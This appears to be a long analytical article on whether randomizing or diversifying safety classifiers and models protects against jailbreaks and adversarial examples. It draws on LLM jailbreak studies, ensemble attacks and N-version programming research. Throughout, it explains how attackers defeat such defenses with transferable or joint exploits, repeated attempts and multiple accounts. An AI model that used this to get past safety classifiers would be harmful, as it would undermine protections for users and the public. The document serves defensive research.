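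Like the averages for whole models, these rates don't determine how often attacks succeed on the same requests. PAIR could defeat both the unprotected model and the one with the reminder on anywhere from 12 to 54 percent of requests.

### Universal and transferable jailbreaks

A *universal* jailbreak works for many harmful requests on one system, while a *transferable* one works on more than one system. The terms are easy to confuse because both sound like measures of how widely a jailbreak works, and because "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models," which introduced adversarial suffixes in 2023, claimed both properties for them. Only transferability affects whether choosing a classifier at random protects against a given harmful request.

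Suppose a service has two safety classifiers, A and B, and an attacker has ten harmful requests.

| Jailbreak | Gets past A | Gets past B | Success against a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for everything | All 10 requests | No requests | 50% on every request |
| A wording that fits only request 1 | Request 1 | Request 1 | 100% on request 1, 0% on the rest |

The first jailbreak is universal on A but does not transfer to B, so the coin toss halves its success rate. The second is far from universal, but the coin toss offers no protection against it because it works on both classifiers. If the attacker has ten wordings of the second kind, one for each request, neither classifier has a universal jailbreak, but the attacker still gets all ten requests past whichever classifier the coin toss selects.

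Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and trains them from written rules that define which content is permitted and which is restricted. Suppose a red team attacks such a classifier with a list of restricted questions, looking for one jailbreak that gets answers to all of them, and finds none. That result is valuable because an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every question has much more work to do. But the red team would still know little about whether a jailbreak that works for one question would also get past another classifier.

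Finding a universal jailbreak against one classifier would not show whether it transfers to others. It might exploit a quirk of that classifier, in which case a second classifier would stop it. Or it might exploit a gap in the written rules, which every classifier trained from those rules could share.

The same uncertainty applies to a classifier and its successor. Suppose an old version misses 10 of 100 known jailbreaks and a retrained version misses 5. If the old version also misses those 5, an attacker can succeed every time with any of them, whether the defender runs the new version alone or chooses between the two by coin toss. If the old version catches all 5, the coin toss limits the attacker to a 50 percent success rate. The miss rates are 10 and 5 percent in both cases, so they don't show whether randomizing would help.

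The first case is probably more likely when one classifier is a retrained version of the other than when the two are unrelated. Developers normally train a new version to catch what the old one missed while keeping what it already caught. If they fully succeed, any jailbreak that gets past the new version also gets past the old one, so keeping the old version in the mixture can only weaken the defense. To check whether they succeeded, they would have to test each version on jailbreaks that got past the other, including new ones made for the retrained version.

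The input a classifier receives may matter as much as its training. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, can classify a request alone or together with the model's answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* gives an example of a jailbreak that the classifier accepts when it receives only the request but catches when it also receives the answer. With only the request, the classifier detected 71.6 percent of the AutoDAN prompts made for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

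The paper also tested its jailbreaks against a perplexity filter, which in some cases stopped more of them than Llama Guard 2 did. But the filter accepted only 88 percent of harmless requests, compared with 98 percent for Llama Guard 2. Average detection rates do not show how many jailbreaks evaded both defenses.

### Using transfer to detect attacks

The main proposal in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, published in May 2026, is to use shared vulnerabilities to screen requests before a large model answers them. Waiting to screen the large model's full answer is slow and expensive. The safeguard first sends the request to a very small *draft model*, which writes 20 quick answers that users don't see. Llama Guard 2 checks these drafts, and the system refuses the request if more than 15 percent of them (at least four) are unsafe. Otherwise, the large model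 answers.

The safeguard works only if a jailbreak made for the large model also gets unsafe answers from the small one. To measure this, the researchers made about 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large models and collected more than 4 million answers from six small ones, with 125 million to about 1 billion parameters. GCG prompts transferred at rates of up to 88 percent, and AutoDAN prompts at rates of up to 53 percent, though mostly below 20 percent.

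The formula for these rates counts a prompt only if it works on both models. AutoDAN prompts made for Phi-3-medium had a transfer rate of almost zero. The paper takes AutoDAN's low rates as a sign that its prompts fit their source model closely, but a rate near zero could also mean that the prompts rarely worked even on Phi-3-medium.

Jailbreaks may transfer to the small models at high rates because a model with 125 million parameters has little ability to refuse, rather than because it shares the large models' specific weaknesses. Such a model would be a poor choice for a mixture, since most jailbreaks would defeat it. It works well as a screen, however, because the screen requires a model that gives unsafe answers to harmful requests but almost never to harmless ones.

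The draft model also doesn't have to fail every time. If the drafts were independent, the chance of refusing a request would depend on how often a single draft is unsafe:

| Chance that one draft is unsafe | Refuse if any of 20 is unsafe | Refuse if at least 4 of 20 are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 88% | 13% |
| 20% | 99% | 59% |
| 40% | more than 99.9% | 98% |

The actual drafts come partly from a single search for likely answers, so they are not independent and the true chances will differ, but the calculation still shows why the threshold matters. Refusing at the first unsafe draft catches jailbreaks that transfer only occasionally, but it also blocks harmless requests for which the small model sometimes writes an unsafe draft. Requiring four unsafe drafts avoids most of these mistaken refusals but lets through more of the jailbreaks that transfer poorly.

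The safeguard helped more against attacks that transferred less. Compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the request alone, the safeguard with its best draft model reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 57 percent for GCG but only 7.7 percent for AutoDAN. The paper's headline figure of 32.4 percent is the average of these two reductions. It excludes PAIR, whose prompts often got past every safeguard on Dolphin.

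The safeguard accepted 98 percent of the harmless requests in a general test of writing, reasoning and knowledge, the same share as Llama Guard 2 alone. Harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, would be a harder test, because a small model might give an answer that the classifier flags as unsafe.

Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while a classifier that reads only the request took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Checking the large model's full answer took up to 8.8 seconds for Phi-3-medium and more than 334 seconds for Qwen 1.5 72B.

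An attacker who knows about the draft model wants a jailbreak that works on the large model but gets only safe or meaningless answers from the small one. The paper argues that such prompts are hard to make because the models use different token vocabularies. That may be true for suffixes, but the small gain against AutoDAN suggests that some attacks already come close to doing this without being designed to. A jailbreak that depends on abilities the small model lacks, such as following long, complicated instructions, might get past the screen for that reason alone.

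## Attacks built against the whole set, and repeated attempts

Most transfer rates measure how often an exploit developed on one configuration works on the others. An attacker who knows the whole set can instead search for an exploit that works on every configuration. A low transfer rate doesn't rule out such an exploit, because the tested exploits weren't designed to work on the whole set. Transfer rates can therefore only understate the overlap this attacker can use.

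Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that image jailbreaks made for one model almost never worked on another. They then formed three sets of eight models and searched for one image that would jailbreak every model in each set. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its set, even on harmful requests not used in the search.

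The joint image works whichever of the eight models the defender draws, so drawing one at random doesn't stop the attack. From the first result alone, a defender might have expected random selection to limit the attacker's success rate to about one in eight. The joint image failed on models outside its set, so a model that the attacker doesn't know about could still help, but the defense would then depend on secrecy.

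### A randomized pair that was weaker than one network

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a 90/10 mixture of two image classifiers, which is the best-documented case of a randomized defense that failed against a joint attack. They used standard adversarial training for the first network and trained the second on images altered to fool the first. In their tests, the pair was much more robust than a single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defense in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) and attacked it with a method designed for mixtures.

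The table gives *robust accuracy*, the share of attacked images that a system still classifies correctly, for five network designs on CIFAR-10. The attacker may change each color value by at most 8/255 of its range.

| Network design | One network, standard adversarial training | Pair, original attack | Pair, attack suited to mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
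| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

With ResNet-20, the pair scored 15.4 percentage points higher than the single network under the original attack but 5.0 points lower under the new one. The same reversal occurred on three other image collections. On ImageNet, where the attacker's changes could be only half as large, the single network scored 24.33 percent, while the pair scored 35.92 percent under the original attack and 19.54 percent under the new one.

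The original attack changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the two networks' average error, weighted by how often the defender uses each one. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for simple linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking a single in-between classifier that may not be in the defender's mixture.

Suppose the attacker may move a point by up to 1 unit in any direction. Classifier A fails if the point moves at least 0.8 units east, and classifier B fails if it moves at least 0.8 units north. If the defender chooses between them with a fair coin, the attacker can succeed half the time by moving the point straight east or straight north. The averaging attack moves it northeast, which is only 0.71 units in each direction and fools neither classifier. A tester who used only this attack would conclude that the mixture is perfectly safe. If the limit were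 1.2 units, the same attack would move the point 0.85 units in each direction and fool both classifiers every time, so averaging can find joint exploits when the limit is large enough.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack considers the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's expected accuracy. The old attack did worse when run with ten random restarts. The ResNet-20 pair's measured robust accuracy rose from 61.10 to 62.95 percent, because the restarts were used to increase the average error, which doesn't necessarily fool more networks.

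The two networks' separate results were enough to rule out the 61.10 percent. An attacker could always defeat the second network, and could defeat the first on 54.34 percent of images. By aiming at the first network on those images and at the second on the rest, the attacker would hold a 90/10 mixture to a robust accuracy of at most

$$0.1 \times 54.34 + 0.9 \times 45.66 = 46.5 \text{ percent},$$

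even if no altered image ever fooled both. The measured 40.71 percent is close to 0.9 × 45.66, or 41.1 percent, which is what the mixture would score if every image that could be altered to fool the first network could also be altered to fool both. The second network therefore seems to have added almost nothing. Anyone testing a mixture can make this check by letting the attacker pick, for each input, the best exploit against any single member.

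The comparison in the table isn't quite even, because the single network faced an older attack than the pair did. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities under the new attack, and the pair was always most robust when it used only the first network.

They also mixed three networks trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give networks different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87 percent of the images altered to fool one of the others, but almost none of those altered to fool itself. If the defender picks each network equally often, an attack made for one network should succeed about (100 + 13 + 13)/3, or 42 percent of the time. The joint attack reduced the mixture's robust accuracy to 14.88 percent, so it succeeded about 85 percent of the time. If both tests allowed changes of the same size, the estimate based on transfer between networks was too low by about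 half.

Randomizing can still help somewhat against a joint attack. In their later work, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained each new member on images altered to fool the whole mixture. Five ResNet-20 networks trained this way reached 47.35 percent robust accuracy, compared with 41.99 percent for one network. Five MobileNets reached 49.91 percent, compared with 46.22 percent for one. These gains of about 4 to 5 points are much smaller than the 15 points first claimed for the pair.

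*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly argues that resisting one fixed attack proves little about a language model defense, because attackers can often break the defense by adapting existing methods to it.

### What a joint exploit costs

Randomizing defenses could still help if a joint exploit exists but takes too much work to find. The evidence on this is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues needed about as many search steps to break eight models as to break one, but each step has to run all eight models, so the computation still grows with the set.

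*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which describes altered images that steer what an AI agent selects when it uses a computer, found greater difficulty in attacking several models at once. An image that had to work on three models was harder to find, even with three times as many search steps, and it succeeded less often than images made for each model separately. A joint exploit can therefore be weaker than the individual ones. That would lower the minimum success rate it guarantees an attacker, though it may still do better against a randomized defense than any exploit in a table of single-target exploits.

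*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* tests text jailbreaks on 16 models that accept images but were given only text. The researchers developed each adversarial suffix on two models at once and tried it on the other 14. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent across those 14, and was often high on models built from the same language model as the two used to develop it. A defender who mixes versions of one language model is therefore most vulnerable to this kind of attack. Because success rates varied so widely, a defender could learn little about any particular mixture from an average over the 14 models.

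Developing an exploit on several models can also help against commercial models whose internals the attacker can't see. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), altered images developed on three open models fooled leading commercial models 81.4 percent of the time. When the attacker used fewer models, the rate was as low as 60.0 percent. Finding an image took about four minutes. But *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found no clear difference between exploits developed on one network and on as many as seven in an experiment with small image classifiers.

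Attackers can also limit the computation needed to use many models. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used only 4 of 20 image models at each step of the search and varied which 4 they used. This raised transfer by 8.5 percent over existing attacks that used the same amount of computation. An attacker without access to a model's internals may be able to develop an attack on an imitation of it, since Angell and colleagues found that suffixes developed on a distilled student often transferred to its teacher.

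Defenses that randomize the input have a poor record of increasing the computation an attack needs. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) retested five such defenses for image classifiers using ordinary attacks, without averaging over many random draws at every step as many researchers had assumed was necessary. The attacks succeeded between 96.1 and 100 percent of the time. Against one defense, the attack took 200 gradient calculations instead of 30,000. An ordinary attack takes many steps and meets a new draw at each, so it averages over the randomness anyway. A mixture of very different models may be harder to attack this way, but the result is a reason to measure the extra computation rather than assume it.

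Even an expensive joint exploit can be worth finding if the attacker can reuse it. Suppose a defender draws equally among *m* configurations, and finding an exploit for one of them costs as much as sending *s* attempts. It always works on that configuration and never on the others, so the attacker needs an average of *m* attempts per request. Suppose a joint exploit costs *m* times as much to find but works every time. For *n* requests, the two approaches cost

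$$s + mn \quad \text{and} \quad ms + n.$$

The joint exploit takes less work once *n* exceeds *s*, regardless of the number of configurations. If a search takes as much work as 1,000 attempts, an attacker with 100 requests does better to retry the single-target exploit, while one with 10,000 requests does better to look for a joint exploit, and neither is limited to a success rate of 1/*m*.

### Repeated attempts

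If an exploit breaks a share *q* of the mixture, weighted by how often the defender uses each configuration, and the defender makes a fresh draw for each attempt, then the chance that at least one of *t* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^t.$$

| Share of the mixture broken | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

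The attacker can send the same text on every attempt, so adding configurations only delays success. With a hundred equally likely configurations and an exploit that breaks only one of them, 299 attempts give a 95 percent chance of success. A computer program can make that many attempts quickly if nobody stops it.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They tested it on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. When the system used the same noise every time, resending an image never changed the result. With fresh noise for each attempt, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with the usual 100 copies per vote.

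The same researchers argue that randomness contributes little to robustness even against an attacker with one attempt, because three randomized defenses did about as well when their randomness was fixed. Their results for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, don't fit this claim well. Its robust accuracy was 88 percent with random noise and 67 percent with fixed noise, but alternating between just two noise patterns brought it back to 83 percent. A little randomness can help against a single attempt, though an attacker who keeps trying can exploit it.

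Repeated attempts help an attacker only if something changes between them. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes this point about jailbreak tests that count the best of many tries, where the variation must come from random changes to the prompt or from a random target or defense. One of its own experiments sent the same text a hundred times to a model with almost no randomness, so the attempts barely differed. Against a mixture, they would have differed even with the same text.

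The formula applies to one request at a time, and using an average success rate for *q* can greatly overstate what retries achieve. Suppose an exploit has a 50 percent chance of success per attempt on half of all requests and a 1 percent chance on the other half. The average is 25.5 percent, and with that value the formula gives a 95 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The true figure is 55 percent, because the chance on the harder half stays at 1 percent for every attempt.

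Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreak data for 159 harmful requests and several commercial and open models. For each request, success grew with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose more slowly because a few requests were very hard to jailbreak. The exception was Llama 3 8B, on which every request eventually succeeded. These attempts targeted single models, but the same arithmetic holds for a mixture.

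An attacker who would accept any of many harmful answers can switch to another request instead of retrying a hard one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) separates this case from retries on one request. If each attempt uses a new, randomly chosen request, the formula should use the average success rate, and the attacker in the example above does have a 95 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

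### Mixing compared with requiring agreement

Retries reverse the result of the earlier example with 100 harmful requests, in which a coin toss between safety classifiers A and B did better than either alone. There, one altered version defeats both classifiers on 20 requests. On another 40, the attacker can defeat at least one classifier but not both with the same version. On these 40, each attempt has an even chance of meeting a classifier that it defeats, so after *t* attempts per request the attacker has succeeded on an average of

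$$20 + 40\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^t}\right)$$

requests.

| Defense | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Coin toss, fresh draw each time | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Answer only if both classifiers permit it | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The coin toss is better than B alone only if the attacker has a single attempt. It is worse with two attempts, and with unlimited attempts the attacker succeeds on every request where either classifier is vulnerable. Retrying doesn't help the attacker against the rule that requires agreement, because only a shared exploit gets through and each classifier always gives the same verdict on the same prompt.

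In this example, requiring both A and B to approve a request blocks 5 percent of harmless requests, assuming they never wrongly flag the same one. B alone blocks 3 percent, and the coin toss blocks 2.5 percent. If B wrongly flagged everything that A did, requiring both to approve would block only 3 percent, the same as B alone. With ten classifiers that each wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless requests, requiring all ten to approve could block anywhere from 2 to 20 percent, depending on how much their errors overlap.

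Harmless users can retry too. In the example, the classifiers never both flag a harmless request, so a harmless user refused by the coin toss will get through after enough attempts. With unlimited retries, the coin toss has the same result as blocking only the requests that both classifiers flag, which lets through 60 harmful requests and refuses no harmless ones. A defender who wants that balance can use that rule instead, so users don't have to resend their requests.

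Agreement is less secure between whole language models that sample their answers. If a jailbreak has an independent 10 percent chance of working on each of two models, one attempt gets past both 1 percent of the time, but a hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 63 percent. Joint attacks also matter here, because the 20 in the table includes only requests on which a shared exploit exists, and a tester who looks only for single-target exploits would find fewer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests combinations of defenses. Because stacking defenses can make a model less useful, it compares the usefulness of the defended models before choosing which combinations to study further.

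### Account bans and fixed draws

The retry formula assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. Suppose the provider instead closes the account after each failed attempt with probability *d*. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,d}.$$

If an exploit breaks 25 percent of the mixture, an attacker who keeps retrying has a 25 percent chance of succeeding before being banned if every failure leads to a ban, 40 percent if half do, and 77 percent if one in ten does. A strict ban therefore restores the single-attempt result, in which the coin toss beats B alone. But an attacker with ten accounts and one attempt on each again has a 94 percent chance of success, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

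Wrong refusals limit how strict a provider can be. If the coin toss wrongly flags 2.5 percent of harmless requests, a harmless user who sends 100 of them has a 92 percent chance of at least one flag. Closing accounts after the first flag would drive away most regular users, so a provider has to tolerate several flags, and attackers can use that tolerance to try again. In the 100-request example, a second attempt already makes mixing the worse choice.

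The defender could also draw a configuration once for each user and keep it. Repeating an exploit then achieves nothing, but the attacker can try an exploit for A and then one for B. After those two attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 50 requests if the account uses A and on 45 if it uses B, an average of 47.5. This is the members' average risk, the same as for an attacker who learns the draw in advance. For the defender, it is better than the 60 that unlimited attempts achieve against fresh draws, but worse than the 45 from giving every user B. An attacker with enough accounts will eventually have one on each classifier and can again succeed on all 60.

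Tying the draw to the text of the request also prevents exact repeats from getting a new draw, whichever account sends them. It fails if the attacker can get a new draw by changing the text slightly without breaking the exploit. Jailbreaks in ordinary language probably allow many such changes. Adversarial suffixes may allow fewer, because they tend to stop working after small edits.

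## Building configurations that fail on different inputs

A defender whose configurations share too many exploits could try to build configurations that share fewer. Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, different teams write versions of the same program, and a vote among the versions decides the output. Many users of the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, and therefore that a majority would almost never be wrong on the same input.

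### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work among themselves. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

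The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, already tested on several million inputs. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, and three or more on less than one. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs and three or more on 704, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

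The overlap varied greatly between pairs, as these four examples show. The last column multiplies the two programs' failure rates.

| Programs | Failures of each | Inputs on which both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2.2 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11.1 |
| 3 and 16 | 2,297 and 62 | 0 | 0.1 |

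Program 20 failed on every input that broke program 8, although a student in California wrote one and a student in Virginia wrote the other. Program 22 was the least reliable of all, yet its failures coincided with program 6's only slightly more often than chance would predict. A program's failure rate was therefore a poor predictor of how often it failed on the same inputs as other programs.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

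Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a majority of three programs picked at random would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program on average. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that these are averages, and that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

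Random inputs test a defense much less severely than an attacker does. Programs 6 and 22 fail together on only 15 inputs in a million, which hardly matters if failures happen only by accident. But an attacker who finds one of those inputs can succeed every time, even if the defense chooses between the two programs by coin toss.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's result. They argued that the experiment had used a casual process, too few acceptance tests and a small problem, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later study of six programs in six languages, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

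Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, because two programs can fail on the same input due to different faults in unrelated parts of their code. The UCLA study reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ, whereas Knight and Leveson's specification covered only what the program had to do.

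They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which again found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the study's team. The evidence favors Knight and Leveson on the question the experiment tested, and they had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. The critics were right that the result might not apply to larger programs written by professional teams, but Knight and Leveson had acknowledged this from the start.

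Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. One obstacle is the number of tests needed. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99 percent confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 random tests without a failure, and a limit of once in 10,000 requires ten times as many.

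### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and this alone is enough to create overlap. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, turned this idea into a model. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly built version fails on input *x*. If two teams work separately, both of their versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over random inputs gives

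$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the rate at which the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than independent failures would, even if the teams never communicate and share no code.

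Suppose 10 percent of inputs are hard and half of all versions fail on each of them, while no version fails on the rest. A random version then fails on 5 percent of inputs. If versions failed independently, two random versions would fail together on 0.25 percent of inputs. Instead, they fail together on 2.5 percent (10 percent × 0.5 × 0.5), ten times as many. If the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the second fails with probability 50 percent rather than 5 percent.

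The same calculation applies to Knight and Leveson's programs. Two different programs picked at random failed together on an average of 13.0 inputs per million. The square of the average failure rate accounts for only 0.5 of these, and the variance accounts for the other 12.5.

Joint failure matters most in systems that need only one working version. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. Similarly, if a service blocks any prompt that either of two safety classifiers flags, a harmful prompt gets through only when both miss it.

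An attacker facing a randomized defense chooses the input *x*. If the defender draws from a very large number of versions built by the same process, *x* defeats a fraction of about θ(*x*) of them. In the example, the attacker can therefore succeed about half the time by sending a hard input. Adding versions reduces the chance that all of them fail on a random input, but it does not lower the attacker's 50 percent success rate.

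A small set can be much worse, because all its versions may happen to fail on the same input. Suppose there are 1,000 hard inputs, and each version fails on each input with an independent probability of one half. With five versions, all five fail on about 31 of the inputs, and an attacker who finds one of these succeeds every time. With 20 versions, probably no input makes all of them fail, but at least one almost certainly makes 16 or more fail. Real faults usually affect many related inputs, so the attacker would have fewer separate chances than in this example.

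### Making the development methods differ

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that all teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped this assumption and considered *forced diversity*, in which a project manager makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, then

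$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. Two versions, one from each method, then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. To see the range of outcomes, suppose each method has its own hard 10 percent of inputs, on which half of its versions fail.

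| Inputs that are hard under A and B | Covariance | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10% | +2.25 points | 2.5% |
| Two unrelated sets, with 1% of inputs in both | 0 | 0.25% |
| Two sets with no input in common | −0.25 points | 0% |

In every row, each version fails on 5 percent of inputs. Using two methods helps even when the covariance is positive. The product of two numbers is never larger than the average of their squares, so the versions in an A–B pair fail together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair.

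Negative covariance is possible but rare in the evidence. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. They call the second case contrived and see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

Adding a version from a very different method can also make a pair worse if that method produces bad versions. Suppose half of all A versions fail on the hardest 10 percent of inputs and none fail on the rest, while B versions fail 60 percent of the time on the hard inputs and 90 percent of the time on the rest. The covariance between their failure rates is negative because B does better where A does worse. But an A and B pair fails together on 3 percent of inputs, compared with 2.5 percent for two A versions, so the defender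 would do better with two A versions.

The benefit also depends on how the system combines its versions. Littlewood and Miller show that if one working version is enough and the methods are otherwise equally good, it is best to use every available method and spread the versions as evenly as possible among them. For example, with five versions and three methods (A, B and C), A-A-B-B-C is better than A-A-A-B-C. No such simple rule holds when the system takes a majority vote among three versions. Littlewood and colleagues show that mixing methods can even increase failures in that case.

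*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) extended the analysis to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. If one of two identical pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. A pump of a different design may have trouble under different conditions. Engineers often go further and give each subsystem different sensors and principles of operation. Littlewood and colleagues caution that this can help but doesn't guarantee that the systems fail independently, because the designers of both may find the same situations difficult.

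### Vulnerabilities shared by operating systems

Security researchers can sometimes measure overlap from records of real flaws. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined entries from 1994 to 2011 in the US National Vulnerability Database. They counted the vulnerabilities that affected more than one of 11 operating systems from the Windows, Linux, BSD and Solaris families. Most pairs of systems shared relatively few vulnerabilities.

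The goal is to protect a service that runs on several machines and keeps working as long as an attacker compromises only a few of them. If all the machines run the same system, an attacker who finds one unknown flaw can use it against every machine. If they run different systems with no shared flaws, the attacker must find a new flaw for each machine, and the vendor may fix the first before the attacker finds the last.

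Garcia and colleagues cautiously assumed that if a vulnerability is listed for two systems, a single exploit can break both. Their counts may overstate the overlap, since an attacker may need to write a separate exploit for each system. The counts may also miss some shared flaws, because the database contains only those that someone has found and reported. The researchers warn against drawing definitive conclusions from the database.

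The result is more encouraging than Knight and Leveson's, but the two are hard to compare because a count of shared flaws does not measure how often two systems fail on the same input. The low counts mainly suggest that some systems share fewer flaws than others, and that replacing one system with another can reduce the risk.

### Image classifiers that differ by training

With neural networks, developers can take a more direct approach and train them to have different weaknesses. Ensemble adversarial training did this for the digit-reading networks in MTDeep and made mixing them much more useful. However, each attack tested targeted only one network, so the result doesn't show how well the mixture would resist an attack on all of them at once.

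Under such an attack, Dbouk and Shanbhag's mixture of three networks trained with DVERGE failed about 85 percent of the time, although transfer between the networks was only about 13 percent. The reason may be that an attacker can try many alterations of an image. If each alteration that fools the first network has an independent 13 percent chance of fooling each of the other two, about one in 59 fools all three. An attacker who could try 200 such alterations would have a 97 percent chance of finding one that does. Alterations of the same image are not independent, but shared exploits can still be common enough for an attacker to find even when a typical exploit rarely transfers.

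Defenders will probably see gains closer to the 4 to 5 percentage points that Dbouk and Shanbhag's own training method achieved under a joint attack than to those estimated from transfer tests.

Accuracy limits how much the networks can differ, as it did for Vorobeychik and Li's spam filters. Two networks that both classify ordinary images correctly must agree on nearly all of them, so they can differ only in how they classify altered images.

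### New models after deployment

Another option is to keep making new configurations that the attacker has never seen. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposed this for the vision systems of cars. An attacker can buy a car, extract its factory-made network and prepare altered road signs that fool every car with the same network. In the proposed design, each car makes its own networks while its computer is idle by copying the factory network, changing the copies' parameters at random and retraining them. The car uses a copy only if it is accurate enough on ordinary images.

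The car runs several copies on each image, rather than picking one at random, and uses the majority's answer. If the copies disagree too much, it treats the image as a possible attack and can ask a person to decide. Running every copy takes more time, but the car can stop once enough copies agree, which made the system up to five times faster.

In the 2019 tests, images altered to fool the factory network also fooled a new one 7 to 17 percent of the time. The extended version, *DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021), reports a much wider range of 7 to 52 percent. At the upper end, one new network would stop only about half of the attacks. Attacks may carry over partly because retraining starts from the factory network, which saves time but could preserve some of its weaknesses.

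Song and colleagues criticized MTDeep for choosing among only three to six networks that the attacker is assumed to know, since the attacker might find one image that fools them all. Their own tests support this concern, as attackers who knew a fixed set of voting networks defeated it 50 to 57 percent of the time. Making new networks in each car avoids the problem as long as the attacker can't obtain them, so the networks act as a secret key.

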